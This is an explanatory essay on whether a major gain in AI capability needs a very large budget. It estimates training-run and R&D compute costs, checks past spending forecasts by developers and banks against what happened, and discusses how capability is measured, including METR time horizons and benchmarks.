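# Whether a Major Gain in AI Capability Requires a Very Large Budget

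## What a frontier model costs and where the money goes

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A few companies build them, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now part of SpaceX). The cost of building one has risen steeply for a decade. Some leaders of these companies say the next models will need tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, while critics say ingenuity, cheaper methods or smaller training runs would be enough.

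People on the two sides of this dispute often mean different things by a model's "budget", and the word has to be defined before anyone can say whether a large one is necessary. It may mean the cost of the few months of computing used to train the model, which is about $1 billion for the largest known model. It may also mean everything a developer has committed to spend on computing over the next two decades, which is nearly $900 billion for Anthropic.

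### How a developer trains and runs a model

*Compute* is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Engineers measure it in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. The calculations run on specialised chips, mostly Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, which developers link together by the tens or hundreds of thousands. The usual reference chip is Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, which performs about 10¹⁵ (a million billion) operations per second at full speed.

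A model is a very large set of adjustable numbers. In *pretraining*, the first and usually largest stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text or other data, and the training software adjusts the numbers after each batch to improve the predictions. In *reinforcement learning*, which comes later, the model attempts tasks, such as programming jobs or mathematics problems, and the software adjusts the numbers according to how well the model did. Much of the computing goes into producing the attempts, which keeps the chips less busy than pretraining does, so a FLOP costs more in reinforcement learning than in pretraining.

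*Inference* means running a trained model. Every answer to a user uses compute, and so does every step a model takes when it works through a task by itself. A developer trains a model once but pays for inference as long as customers use it.

### Five sums called the budget

The narrowest measure of a model's cost is the price of the *final training run*, which produces the released model. *R&D compute* consists of final runs, smaller-scale experiments, the generation of synthetic data (training material that other models write), and models that are never released. A developer's *yearly compute bill* is R&D compute plus the inference that serves customers.

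*Capital expenditure* is money spent on lasting assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. Companies other than the developer do most of this spending. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware, according to Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that is the source of most public numbers in this field. A cloud company such as Amazon buys the chips, records the purchase as capital expenditure and recovers the money through rent, which appears in the developer's compute bill. Adding that bill to the cloud company's capital expenditure therefore counts the same chips twice. Part of the cloud companies' outlay also goes to data-centre leases and power contracts for future capacity, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).

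A *spending commitment* is a contractual promise to pay for computing or infrastructure in future years, and most of the money has not yet been paid. The largest figure in the table below is a spending commitment, which Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, took from Anthropic's filings for its stock-market listing. The cost of a single data centre comes from Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a running collection of estimates.

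| Sum | Whose, and for what | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run | Grok 4, xAI's model of July 2025 | about $1.1 billion | calculation below |
| R&D compute | Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | Epoch AI |
| Yearly compute bill | OpenAI, 2026 | about $50 billion | Epoch AI |
| Capital expenditure | one data centre drawing one gigawatt | $38 billion | Epoch AI |
| Capital expenditure | the largest cloud companies together, 2026 | nearly $700 billion | Axios |
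| Spending commitments | Anthropic, over about two decades | $895 billion | Rijo |

Anthropic's commitments are roughly 800 times the price of the Grok 4 run, but they cover about twenty years rather than a few months. They will presumably fund a great deal of inference and several generations of models, so they are weak evidence of what any one model costs.

### Pricing a training run

Developers seldom publish what a run cost. Outsiders can often estimate its FLOP, though, and from there the price follows by a short calculation. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for Epoch AI, use this formula:

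Cost in dollars = FLOP ÷ (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price of one chip for one hour

The expression in brackets is the number of operations that one chip performs in an hour. Peak speed comes from the manufacturer's specification, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice, which is well below one because they spend time waiting for data and for each other. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for pretraining. For reinforcement learning, they assume 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix. They assume that renting a chip costs $1.50 to $3.00 an hour.

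Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An H100 chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the same value as in Denain and Wu's study. At 25% utilisation, it performs about 8.9 × 10¹⁷ operations an hour, so the run would take about 562 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $1.1 billion.

The $1.1 billion estimate is uncertain. The same run costs $0.6 billion with the most favourable of Denain and Wu's pretraining inputs (35% utilisation, $1.50 an hour) and $2.8 billion with the least favourable. If half of the FLOP went to reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation, the estimate would rise from $1.1 billion to nearly $2 billion. Accounting for xAI's ownership of its data centres would lower it, because a rental price includes the landlord's margin. Anyone outside xAI can probably say only that the run cost about a billion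 dollars, give or take a factor of two or so.

A developer that wants to finish a billion-dollar training run in weeks needs access to a data centre costing tens of billions, but the run uses only a small fraction of the data centre's value. The largest AI data centre known to Epoch AI, which Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle in Indiana, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100 chips and cost about $35 billion. At the same 25% utilisation, it would complete Grok 4's 562 million chip-hours in 33 days and then be free for other work for the rest of its life.

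Grok 4 tops the list of known models, but a larger one may exist. The first model that Epoch AI estimates to have passed 10²⁶ FLOP was Grok 3, also from xAI, in February 2025. Epoch AI expected around 30 such models by the start of 2027 if trends continued. It also finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If the record had kept growing at that rate after July 2025, it would have exceeded 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026, but Epoch AI still ranked Grok 4 first that month. Either the largest runs stopped growing for a time, or some developer has made a larger one without releasing enough information for an estimate. There is too little public information to tell which.

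### How much of the research spending goes to final runs

Denain and Wu wanted to know how much the cost of final training runs understates the cost of developing models. Epoch AI had already estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, with only about $500 million going to the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other work. Because companies rarely disclose how they divide their compute, nobody could tell whether OpenAI was typical.

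In January 2026, two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong and disclosed their R&D compute spending in their prospectuses. Both had also published most of their models, so Denain and Wu could estimate the cost of the final runs separately and compare the two. Developers pay for a model's research months before releasing it, so Denain and Wu matched each period of spending to the models released in a period one quarter later. For MiniMax, they compared spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with the models released in 2025. For Z.ai, they compared spending from July 2024 to June 2025 with the models released from October 2024 to September 2025.

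They took each model's FLOP from Epoch AI's database, or estimated a range where the developer had disclosed too little, and converted it to dollars with the formula above. To account for uncertainty in the inputs, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with randomly drawn values. In each round they applied the same utilisation rate and chip price to all the models, because they reasoned that both depend more on the market than on the particular model.

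The final runs that produced their products accounted for a minority of R&D compute spending at all three companies: 9.6% of $5 billion at OpenAI, 22.6% of $141 million at MiniMax and 12.3% of $216 million at Z.ai. The two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, each spent roughly $30 million on all their final runs in the periods covered.

Developers spend money on experiments because they make a large training run more likely to succeed. In an interview quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas said that a developer wants to be sure it has the right algorithm before committing to a long, expensive pretraining run. A company at the frontier has many plausible directions to try and nobody ahead of it to copy.

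Denain and Wu predict from this that a company trailing the frontier should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share of its research spending on final runs, because it can learn from publications, rumours and the behaviour of other people's models. MiniMax fits the prediction, but Z.ai does not. The MiniMax figure also depends heavily on one product, the video model Hailuo 02, whose final run they could only estimate at between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, the share falls to about 12%, close to the shares at the other two companies. They note that this figure is too low, because they could remove Hailuo from the final runs but not from total research spending.

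Three companies are a small sample, and the error bars on each are wide. Z.ai's total includes only fees paid to outside compute providers. Its prospectus does not list the cost of research on the company's own machines separately, so the share spent on final runs may be even lower.

These are shares of spending, not of computation. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final training does, through failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs, so a dollar spent on them buys fewer operations. If experiments run at half the utilisation of final runs, a final run that takes 10% of the spending accounts for 18% of the FLOP. This difference matters for anyone who reasons from compute rather than cost, but final runs would still be the smaller part.

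If the OpenAI ratio holds at that scale, a frontier developer that needs a billion-dollar run should expect to spend several billion more on the research around it. But a company that already knows which methods work might skip much of that research, and the price of its final run would then be a fair guide to its total costs.

### Chips, staff and electricity

An earlier paper, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), estimated the cost of training 41 models released up to the end of 2023, each among the ten largest by training compute when it was released. Its preferred method, amortisation, starts from the purchase price of the hardware and counts only the value the hardware loses during training, rather than using rental prices. Because newer chips keep offering more speed per dollar, the paper assumes that a chip loses about 28% of its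 value in a year.

The choice of method can change the estimated cost of a model by more than an order of magnitude. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, cost $40 million on the amortised measure, including energy, but the hardware used for it cost about $800 million to acquire. Because the $800 million was needed before training could begin, Cottier and colleagues recommend using acquisition cost to measure the barrier to entry and amortised cost to measure what a model takes to produce. Their estimates based on cloud rental rates were, on average, about twice as high as the amortised ones. By that ratio, Grok 4's $1.1 billion would be nearer $0.5 billion on the amortised measure.

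Accelerator chips made up 44% of the amortised cost of a final run on average, the rest of the servers 29%, the network linking the servers 17% and energy 9%. "The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models" also estimates the cost of the whole development, including experiments and salaries, for four models: GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B, an attempt to replicate GPT-3. Hardware made up 47% to 64% of that total, research staff 29% to 49% including their shares in the company, and energy only 2% to 6%. The staff estimate is rough because it relies on the lists of contributors in the published papers and on guesses about how much of their time each person gave. The staff share was highest for Gemini Ultra, which had 941 named contributors and ran on chips that Google makes cheaply for itself.

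Later accounts suggest that spending on compute has grown relative to salaries. According to Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending, MiniMax spent $142 million on R&D compute and $48 million on staff in the first nine months of 2025, and Z.ai spent $183 million and $72 million in the first half of that year. Staff therefore made up about 25 percent of the two items combined at MiniMax and 28 percent at Z.ai, at or below the bottom of the 2024 range, even though these figures include people who do no research. Lower salaries in China may explain part of the difference. Epoch AI could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other expenses. Of the company's estimated $9.7 billion in total expenses in 2025, R&D compute accounted for $4.1 billion and inference for customers for $2.7 billion, which leaves at most $2.9 billion for salaries and everything else. The Anthropic figures are based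 on press reports of the company's own projections near the end of the year, so they are less reliable than the MiniMax and Z.ai figures, which come from prospectuses.

In the 2024 study, Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model took 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as its final run alone, which now looks too low. The shares that Denain and Wu found imply that total R&D spending was between 4 and 10 times the spending on final runs. The two ranges aren't directly comparable, because Denain and Wu count dollars rather than compute and include all of a company's research, not just the experiments that led to one model. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that research around the final run has grown relative to the run itself since GPT-3.

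The study is best known for projecting that the amortised cost of a frontier run would reach about $1 billion at the start of 2027. The projection starts from GPT-4's $40 million and assumes that costs keep growing 2.4-fold a year, as they had since 2016 (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9). When the study came out, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was already talking of billion-dollar runs within the year and far larger ones to follow. On this trend, a run in mid-2025 should have cost around $300 million. Grok 4 cost perhaps $0.5 billion on the amortised measure, which is above the trend, but by no more than the uncertainty in that estimate. The projection has held up well for a forecast in this field.

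*How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, a short summary of the study by Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), estimated that Gemini Ultra had needed 35 megawatts and that, by naive extrapolation, AI supercomputers would reach a gigawatt by 2029. The New Carlisle site reached about 1.1 gigawatts in 2026, three years before the projected date, although nobody has shown that a single training run uses all of it. Energy can therefore be a small part of the cost and still be a hard limit on construction.

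### How fast the compute bills are growing

The developers' total compute bills have risen faster than the cost of final training runs, which Cottier and colleagues found grew 2.4-fold a year. Epoch AI calculated in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent nearly $10 billion, a rate of close to $40 billion a year, compared with the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to spend on compute in 2026.

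Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $4.4 billion in the same months of 2025, according to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. More than half of the $18.8 billion came in the third quarter.

Neither company's total shows how much went into making new models, because the bill also covers inference for a fast-growing number of customers. A fourfold rise in spending also does not mean a fourfold rise in computation, because the price of computing changes. Chips get cheaper over the long run, so a dollar buys more FLOP each year. In the third quarter of 2026, however, a dollar bought less for Anthropic. Rijo reports that $5.0 billion of its compute, about half of that quarter's bill, came under short-term contracts, which the company says cost significantly more than comparable capacity under its multi-year commitments.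 Anthropic could have paid less for that computing if it had ordered earlier.

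## The claim that the next model needs tens or hundreds of billions

In April 2023 Anthropic told investors that its next frontier model would require a billion dollars of spending. In October 2026 Deutsche Bank's research arm estimated that the hardware for one hypothetical training run would cost about $900 billion. Costs rose a great deal in those years, but much of the difference between the two figures exists because they cover different things.

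### Who named which sum

Anthropic's figure comes from a fundraising pitch deck that TechCrunch obtained. The company planned a model, tentatively called "Claude-Next", that would be ten times more capable than the strongest AI of the day, and expected it to require a billion dollars over 18 months, according to Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI*. AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* (2023) reported that the company hoped to raise $5 billion over two years. The billion was the budget for developing a model, so it is closer to the cost of R&D compute plus salaries than to the cost of a final training run.

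Dario Amodei of Anthropic has since made the forecasts that are most specific and easiest to check. He made one in August 2023, which Fortune (2024) later reported. He made three more in interviews in 2024, with the journalist Ezra Klein (The Decoder), on the podcast In Good Company (Tom's Hardware, *AI models that cost $1 billion to train are underway*), and with the podcaster Lex Fridman (DatacenterDynamics). The table below lists the sums.

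The largest sum in the debate, $5 trillion to $7 trillion, was for expanding the world's capacity to make chips and to power AI, not for building a single model. In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was talking to investors about this expansion. One unnamed source said it could require that much, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman Seeks Trillions of Dollars To Reshape Business of Chips*. Fortune (2024) put the upper figure at 13 times the world's chip sales in 2023. A month earlier the Journal's sources had spoken of $8 billion to $10 billion, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman seeking up to $7T for chip venture* (2024) pointed out. Fortune reported that OpenAI, investors, chipmakers and power suppliers would have built the chip factories together, so the trillions were a guess at what a whole industry would need over many years.

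In the essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast the cost of training clusters, the linked chips and buildings used for a very large training run. Aschenbrenner expected a cluster costing tens of billions of dollars and drawing about a gigawatt around 2026, one costing hundreds of billions around 2028, and one costing over a trillion around 2030.

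Deutsche Bank Research's figure is also for hardware, although it is easy to mistake for the price of a training run. The Chinese news portal Sina reports the bank's calculation in *德银：2030年或迎来超级智能时代 但AI投资回报并不依赖AGI实现* (2026). The bank assumed that training a model at the level of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work) would take 10³⁰ FLOP, 2,000 times the estimate for Grok 4, the largest known run. To finish in four months, a developer would need about 7.8 million of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 26 gigawatts of power, and the hardware would cost about $900 billion.

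The hardware price is believable for that amount of computing. It comes to $35 billion a gigawatt, close to Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion for a present-day data centre. The 10³⁰ FLOP figure is much less certain, because nobody knows what AGI would require. According to 张's *生存还是毁灭？*, an article on the same report for a Chinese financial news site, the bank doesn't expect superintelligence in its base case.

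After the four months, the developer would still have the chips. If they lost 28% of their value a year, the rate that Cottier and colleagues assumed, the run would use up about a tenth of the hardware's value, or some $90 billion. The bank expects the same ratio in 2030, when the hardware would cost about $200 billion and a single run about $20 billion if technical progress and falling costs continue. So the same 10³⁰ FLOP can cost $900 billion, $90 billion, $200 billion or $20 billion, depending on the year and on whether one counts the machines or the use of them.

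In September 2025, Epoch AI projected that, if scaling holds, runs in 2030 will use 10²⁹ FLOP on clusters costing $100 billion, according to a summary by Fabbri (2025) in *AI in 2030 #56*. That is a tenth of the computation Deutsche Bank forecasts, on hardware costing half as much. If the runs last about as long, Deutsche Bank's forecast implies five times as much computing per dollar of hardware in 2030 as Epoch AI's.

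### How the dated forecasts turned out

Anthropic probably did spend the billion dollars projected in its pitch deck within the 18 months. It spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, and that spending was growing severalfold a year, though it covered serving customers and other research as well as one model. Amodei's forecasts were less accurate, at least if he meant the cost of a final training run.

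| When | Amodei's forecast | Known by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | models over $1 billion in 2024, perhaps one of $10 billion by 2025 (Fortune) | no known $1 billion model in 2024; Grok 4 cost about $1.1 billion in July 2025 |
| April 2024 | models near $1 billion in late 2024 or early 2025, up to $10 billion by 2025 or 2026 (The Decoder) | the first roughly on time; no known run near $10 billion |
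| Mid-2024 | $10 billion or $100 billion in "2025, 2026, maybe 2027" (Tom's Hardware) | no known run near either |
| November 2024 | a few billion in 2025, perhaps above $10 billion in 2026, $100 billion clusters by 2027 (DatacenterDynamics) | no known run near $10 billion, but one data centre of about $35 billion |

The entry for 2024 is fairly certain. No known model had passed 10²⁶ FLOP by then, and a run of that size costs about $220 million by the formula used to estimate Grok 4's cost. With the least favourable inputs, it would still cost under $600 million. The later entries are less certain because an undisclosed larger run may exist.

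Amodei expected training costs to grow roughly tenfold a year, but Cottier and colleagues measured growth of 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, starting from Grok 4's $1.1 billion in mid-2025, the first $10 billion training run would come around the start of 2028. The first $100 billion run would come in the second half of 2030, about three years after the latest date Amodei gave.

The forecasts look much better as predictions of developers' total spending. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025, which fits "a few billion", and by the third quarter of 2026 its total compute spending had reached a rate of close to $40 billion a year. In the Fridman interview, Amodei talked about the "scale" at which companies were operating and then about clusters, so it is unclear whether he still meant the price of a run. More recently he has put the cost of training at billions of dollars per system,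 according to *Anthropic AI CEO Dario Amodei Warns $1 Trillion Compute Era*, a report on the cryptocurrency news site Brave New Coin. That figure is hard to reconcile with the Grok 4 estimate unless it includes the research around the final run.

Aschenbrenner's forecast was about clusters from the start, and his figures for 2026 were close. He predicted a cluster that would use about a gigawatt, cost tens of billions of dollars and have the equivalent of a million H100 chips. For Amazon's New Carlisle site, built for Anthropic, the figures are about 1.1 gigawatts, $35 billion and the equivalent of 700,000 H100s.

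The money arrived roughly on schedule, but no known training run cost that much. Deloitte, the consultancy, thinks that demand for compute to train new models has been growing more slowly than in 2023 and 2024, while techniques that improve models after training and the number of queries keep total demand rising. That would explain the pattern, but it is an inference from the same limited public record.

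Amodei's forecasts partly described his own plans, since he controlled a budget. He knew better than outsiders what Anthropic meant to buy, and he had a reason to persuade investors that large purchases were coming. His record is therefore some evidence of how developers planned to spend, but it can't establish that no cheaper route existed.

### Four meanings of "necessary"

When a developer says that it needs $10 billion for its next model, it may be making any of several claims, and the same evidence can refute one of them without refuting the others. It helps to picture a table that lists, for each capability and date, the smallest budget with which anyone could reach that capability by that date. The budget is smaller for later dates because methods improve and chips get cheaper.

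On the strongest reading of the claim, a developer could never reach the capability with less money, however long it waited. This is hard to prove because it rules out every cheaper method that might be found later, and a single cheap success would refute it.

Most forecasters instead have a deadline in mind, as Deutsche Bank does with 2030. They are claiming only that nobody could reach the capability *by that date* on a smaller budget. A developer that reproduces the model two years later for a fiftieth of the price does not refute this claim.

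A company competing for customers usually wants to reach a major gain in capability before its best rival does, so the sum it needs depends on what that rival spends. If every leading developer halved its budget, the budget needed to win would fall too, with no change in the technology. The amount a company says it needs therefore partly reflects its competitors' spending. Spending more to be first also makes sense only if being first is valuable, and *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) suggests that spending billions to build the biggest models may be a poor sales pitch.

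Finally, a developer may need the money to offer the capability to many users, which mostly means paying for inference. Anthropic spent $2.7 billion on inference for customers in 2025, more than twice the estimated cost of the Grok 4 training run. The price of using AI at a fixed level of performance has been falling about 13-fold a year, according to Epoch AI figures reported by 张, but bills have kept rising because people use more AI and want better models. Serving billions of people who use AI all day might require something on the scale of Altman's plan for several trillion dollars of chip factories, but training one model does not.

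A budget is sufficient if spending it would bring the capability, and necessary, in any of these senses, if nothing smaller would. An expensive model that disappoints is evidence that its budget was not sufficient, while a cheap model that succeeds is evidence that a large budget is not necessary. If an expensive model succeeds, its budget was enough, but that is little evidence of whether half the money would also have been enough.

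Even if a large budget is necessary, it may not be sufficient. According to 新浪网, Deutsche Bank lists several constraints that more money does not quickly remove: some electrical transformers take up to three years to arrive, grid connections are slow, and high-quality public text may run out between 2026 and 2032. Models can write more text, but somebody has to check that it is reliable. In the investor's newsletter *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina*, dcahn goes further, arguing that the rush to fund scaling may make AGI less likely over the next ten to twenty years. On this view, large companies hire researchers out of PhD programmes to work on ideas that should produce results within three years, so fewer people pursue the unpopular ideas that take longer.

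### The argument in four premises

Most people who say the next major gain needs tens of billions of dollars rely on some version of an argument based on *effective compute*, which is the physical compute used in training multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year. If a developer uses ten times as many FLOP and a method that needs a third as many for the same result, effective compute rises 30-fold.

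1. Capability rises predictably with effective compute.
2. A major gain in capability takes a large multiple of the effective compute behind today's best model.
3. Better methods and cheaper chips cannot supply that multiple in time.
4. Buying the part that they cannot supply costs tens of billions of dollars.

If all four claims are true, a developer that wants the gain in time has to spend tens of billions. The argument depends heavily on the deadline. If it were about reaching the capability at all, the claim about methods and chips would have to hold forever.

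The main objection to predictability is that past trends may not continue, because developers are running short of good text and, as dcahn argued, GPT-5 improved only incrementally on its predecessors. Later progress has weakened the point about GPT-5. By October 2026, leading models had a success rate of about 50% on software tasks that take a human expert 16 hours, whereas GPT-4 in 2023 reached that rate on tasks that take four minutes, according to figures from the evaluator METR cited by Deutsche Bank.

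The objection to the large multiple is that nobody has established how much effective compute a major gain takes, or even what counts as one. In March 2026, Morgan Stanley predicted a transformative leap within months and cited Elon Musk's view of what ten times the compute would do for language model training (Fortune, 2026). Deutsche Bank's figure of 10³⁰ FLOP is 2,000 times the largest known run. The whole dispute could depend on which multiple is closer to the truth, because at Grok 4's price per FLOP, ten times the compute would cost about $11 billion and 2,000 times would cost over $2 trillion.

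Critics of the view that methods and chips cannot close the gap usually cite DeepSeek, a Chinese company that said it had trained a leading model in two months for less than $6 million on reduced-capacity chips (Deutsche Bank, 2025). The chip market gives that view some support, at least over short periods. 张 reports that the cost of renting a GPU for a year rose by about a third over the year to October 2026.

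The price itself is open to objection because it often includes hardware that will outlast the training run. By Deutsche Bank's ratio, a $5 billion run needs $50 billion of hardware. The objection is stronger if the developer can rent the hardware than if it has to raise the whole sum.

### How the date changes the price

If the best model today cost $1 billion to train, training a model with 100 times its effective compute would cost $100 billion with today's methods and chips.

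Now suppose that methods improve 3-fold a year, so that each year a developer needs a third as many FLOP for the same result, and that hardware improves 1.37-fold a year, so that each dollar buys 37% more FLOP. Together they make the goal 3 × 1.37 = 4.11 times cheaper each year. After *t* years the run costs:

$100 billion ÷ 4.11ᵗ

That is about $24 billion after one year, $6 billion after two and $1.4 billion after three. A few months later it falls below the $1 billion that the original model cost. These inputs are illustrative, and the answer is sensitive to them:

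| Yearly change | Today | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods 3-fold better, hardware 1.37-fold | $100 billion | $24 billion | $6 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Methods 2-fold better, hardware 1.37-fold | $100 billion | $36 billion | $13 billion | $4.9 billion |
| Methods 3-fold better, chip prices up a third | $100 billion | $44 billion | $20 billion | $8.8 billion |

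Under the first row's assumptions, one person could say the model needs more than $20 billion and another could say it needs less than $2 billion, and both would be right if they meant dates two years apart. The price falls by about 11% a month, so even a short delay matters. In the last row, chip prices rise by a third every year, as rental prices did in the year to October 2026. Three such years in a row would be unusual, but the run would then cost six times as much as in the first row.

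These prices cover only the final run. A developer that had to finish the $24 billion run in four months would need about $240 billion of hardware, at Deutsche Bank's ten-to-one ratio of hardware cost to run cost. The research around the run would be an additional cost. This is one reason a claim of hundreds of billions can be correct even when the run itself costs tens of billions.

The same reasoning raises a doubt about Deutsche Bank's projection. Its hardware bill falls from $900 billion in October 2026 to $200 billion by 2030, or roughly 1.4- to 1.6-fold a year, which is about what falling hardware prices alone would produce. The requirement seems to stay at 10³⁰ FLOP. If that figure assumes today's methods, and methods improve 3-fold a year for three years, the same model would need 27 times fewer FLOP and the hardware would cost about $7 billion instead of $200 billion. Perhaps methods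 won't improve that fast, or perhaps the bank already allowed for improvement when it chose 10³⁰. Either way, the result depends far more on the assumption about methods than on the price of a chip.

On the first row's assumptions, a developer that waits three years instead of one to train the model saves about $23 billion but gets the model two years later. It also depends on others to pay for the experiments that improve the methods in the meantime. If every developer waited, the methods would improve more slowly, and the cheaper run would take longer to become possible.

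## What counts as a major capability gain

The argument for large budgets depends on the assumption that a major gain in capability takes a large multiple of today's effective compute. Testing that assumption requires a way to measure gains, but a new model can look slightly better than its predecessor on one common measure and ten times better on another.

### Five measures of capability

Developers train a language model to lower its *loss*, a measure of prediction error. The model assigns a probability to each piece of text that might come next, and the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the pieces that did come next. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have some loss. Loss changes smoothly with compute, which makes it convenient for planning training runs, but it is a poor guide to usefulness. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*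 (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) cites a loss of 5.16 for GPT-2 and 4.36 for GPT-3. It is impossible to tell from that 16% fall which new tasks GPT-3 could do.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks, usually scored from 0% to 100%. Scores can rise quickly. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that the strongest models could barely beat Slay the Spire, a strategy video game, but half a year later won more than nine runs in ten at its base difficulty. A much better player could now raise that score by only a few points. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) points out that benchmarks also favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train their models for the test.

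Epoch AI combines many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. It assumes that each model has one underlying level of capability and that the model's score on any benchmark follows an S-shaped curve as that level rises. It then finds the levels that best explain all the scores. The index keeps rising after models reach the maximum score on individual benchmarks, but its units have no meaning outside the index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164, but a buyer can't tell what a two-point lead means in practice. The order also depends on the field, with Fable 5.1 leading by 167 to 164 in software engineering.

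The *time horizon* is easier to interpret. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. For each model, it fits a curve that predicts the chance of success on a task from how long the task takes people. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model has a predicted 50% chance of success. It measures how hard a task the model can do, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

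*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November report (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025 and is doubling about every 3.6 months.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than their level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid an earlier METR analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The estimated growth rate also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time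 since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

Multiplying an AI model's time horizon by a given factor is harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

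Models also do worse where success is a matter of judgement. In METR's November tests, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares METR-style horizons with OpenAI's and Google's data on AI use inside the two companies, and finds that the METR-style horizons are 33 and 41 times longer at 80% success. Naam extrapolated those horizons from Epoch's index, so the exact ratios deserve little weight, but METR has also found that models do worse on messier tasks.

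Value to users, which is what customers pay for, is the hardest of the five to measure. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot on one task, making a model-training script run faster. Participants were randomly assigned either Anthropic's Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours of their own work as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees, although two of them top its index.

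Some users would gain nothing from a better model. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks. They built their benchmark around fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design and cybersecurity.

### When a fixed budget catches up

Some of these measures have a ceiling and others don't. This difference determines whether a developer with a fixed budget can catch up with one whose budget keeps growing.

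Gundlach and colleagues first used loss to compare two developers who each start with $1,000 to train a model. One spends $1,000 on every later model, while the other multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year. For both, hardware provides 1.4 times as much computation per dollar each year, and methods become 2.8 times as efficient. The first developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold a year, and the second's grows 14-fold.

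They took the relation between loss and compute from a published scaling law: loss = 1.7 + A × C⁻ᵅ, where C is effective compute, A is a constant and α is about 0.155. No amount of compute removes the 1.7. If *a* and *b* are the yearly growth factors of the two developers' effective compute, and C₀ is the amount they start with, the gap in loss after *t* years is:

A(aᵗC₀)⁻ᵅ − A(bᵗC₀)⁻ᵅ

The gap rises at first, then closes because both terms shrink towards zero. With the paper's numbers, it peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years, when the growing developer is spending 70 times as much as the other. After ten years, that developer is spending more than 300,000 times as much, and the gap has fallen to 0.09. With an older scaling law, in which loss falls more slowly, the gap peaks after about ten years.

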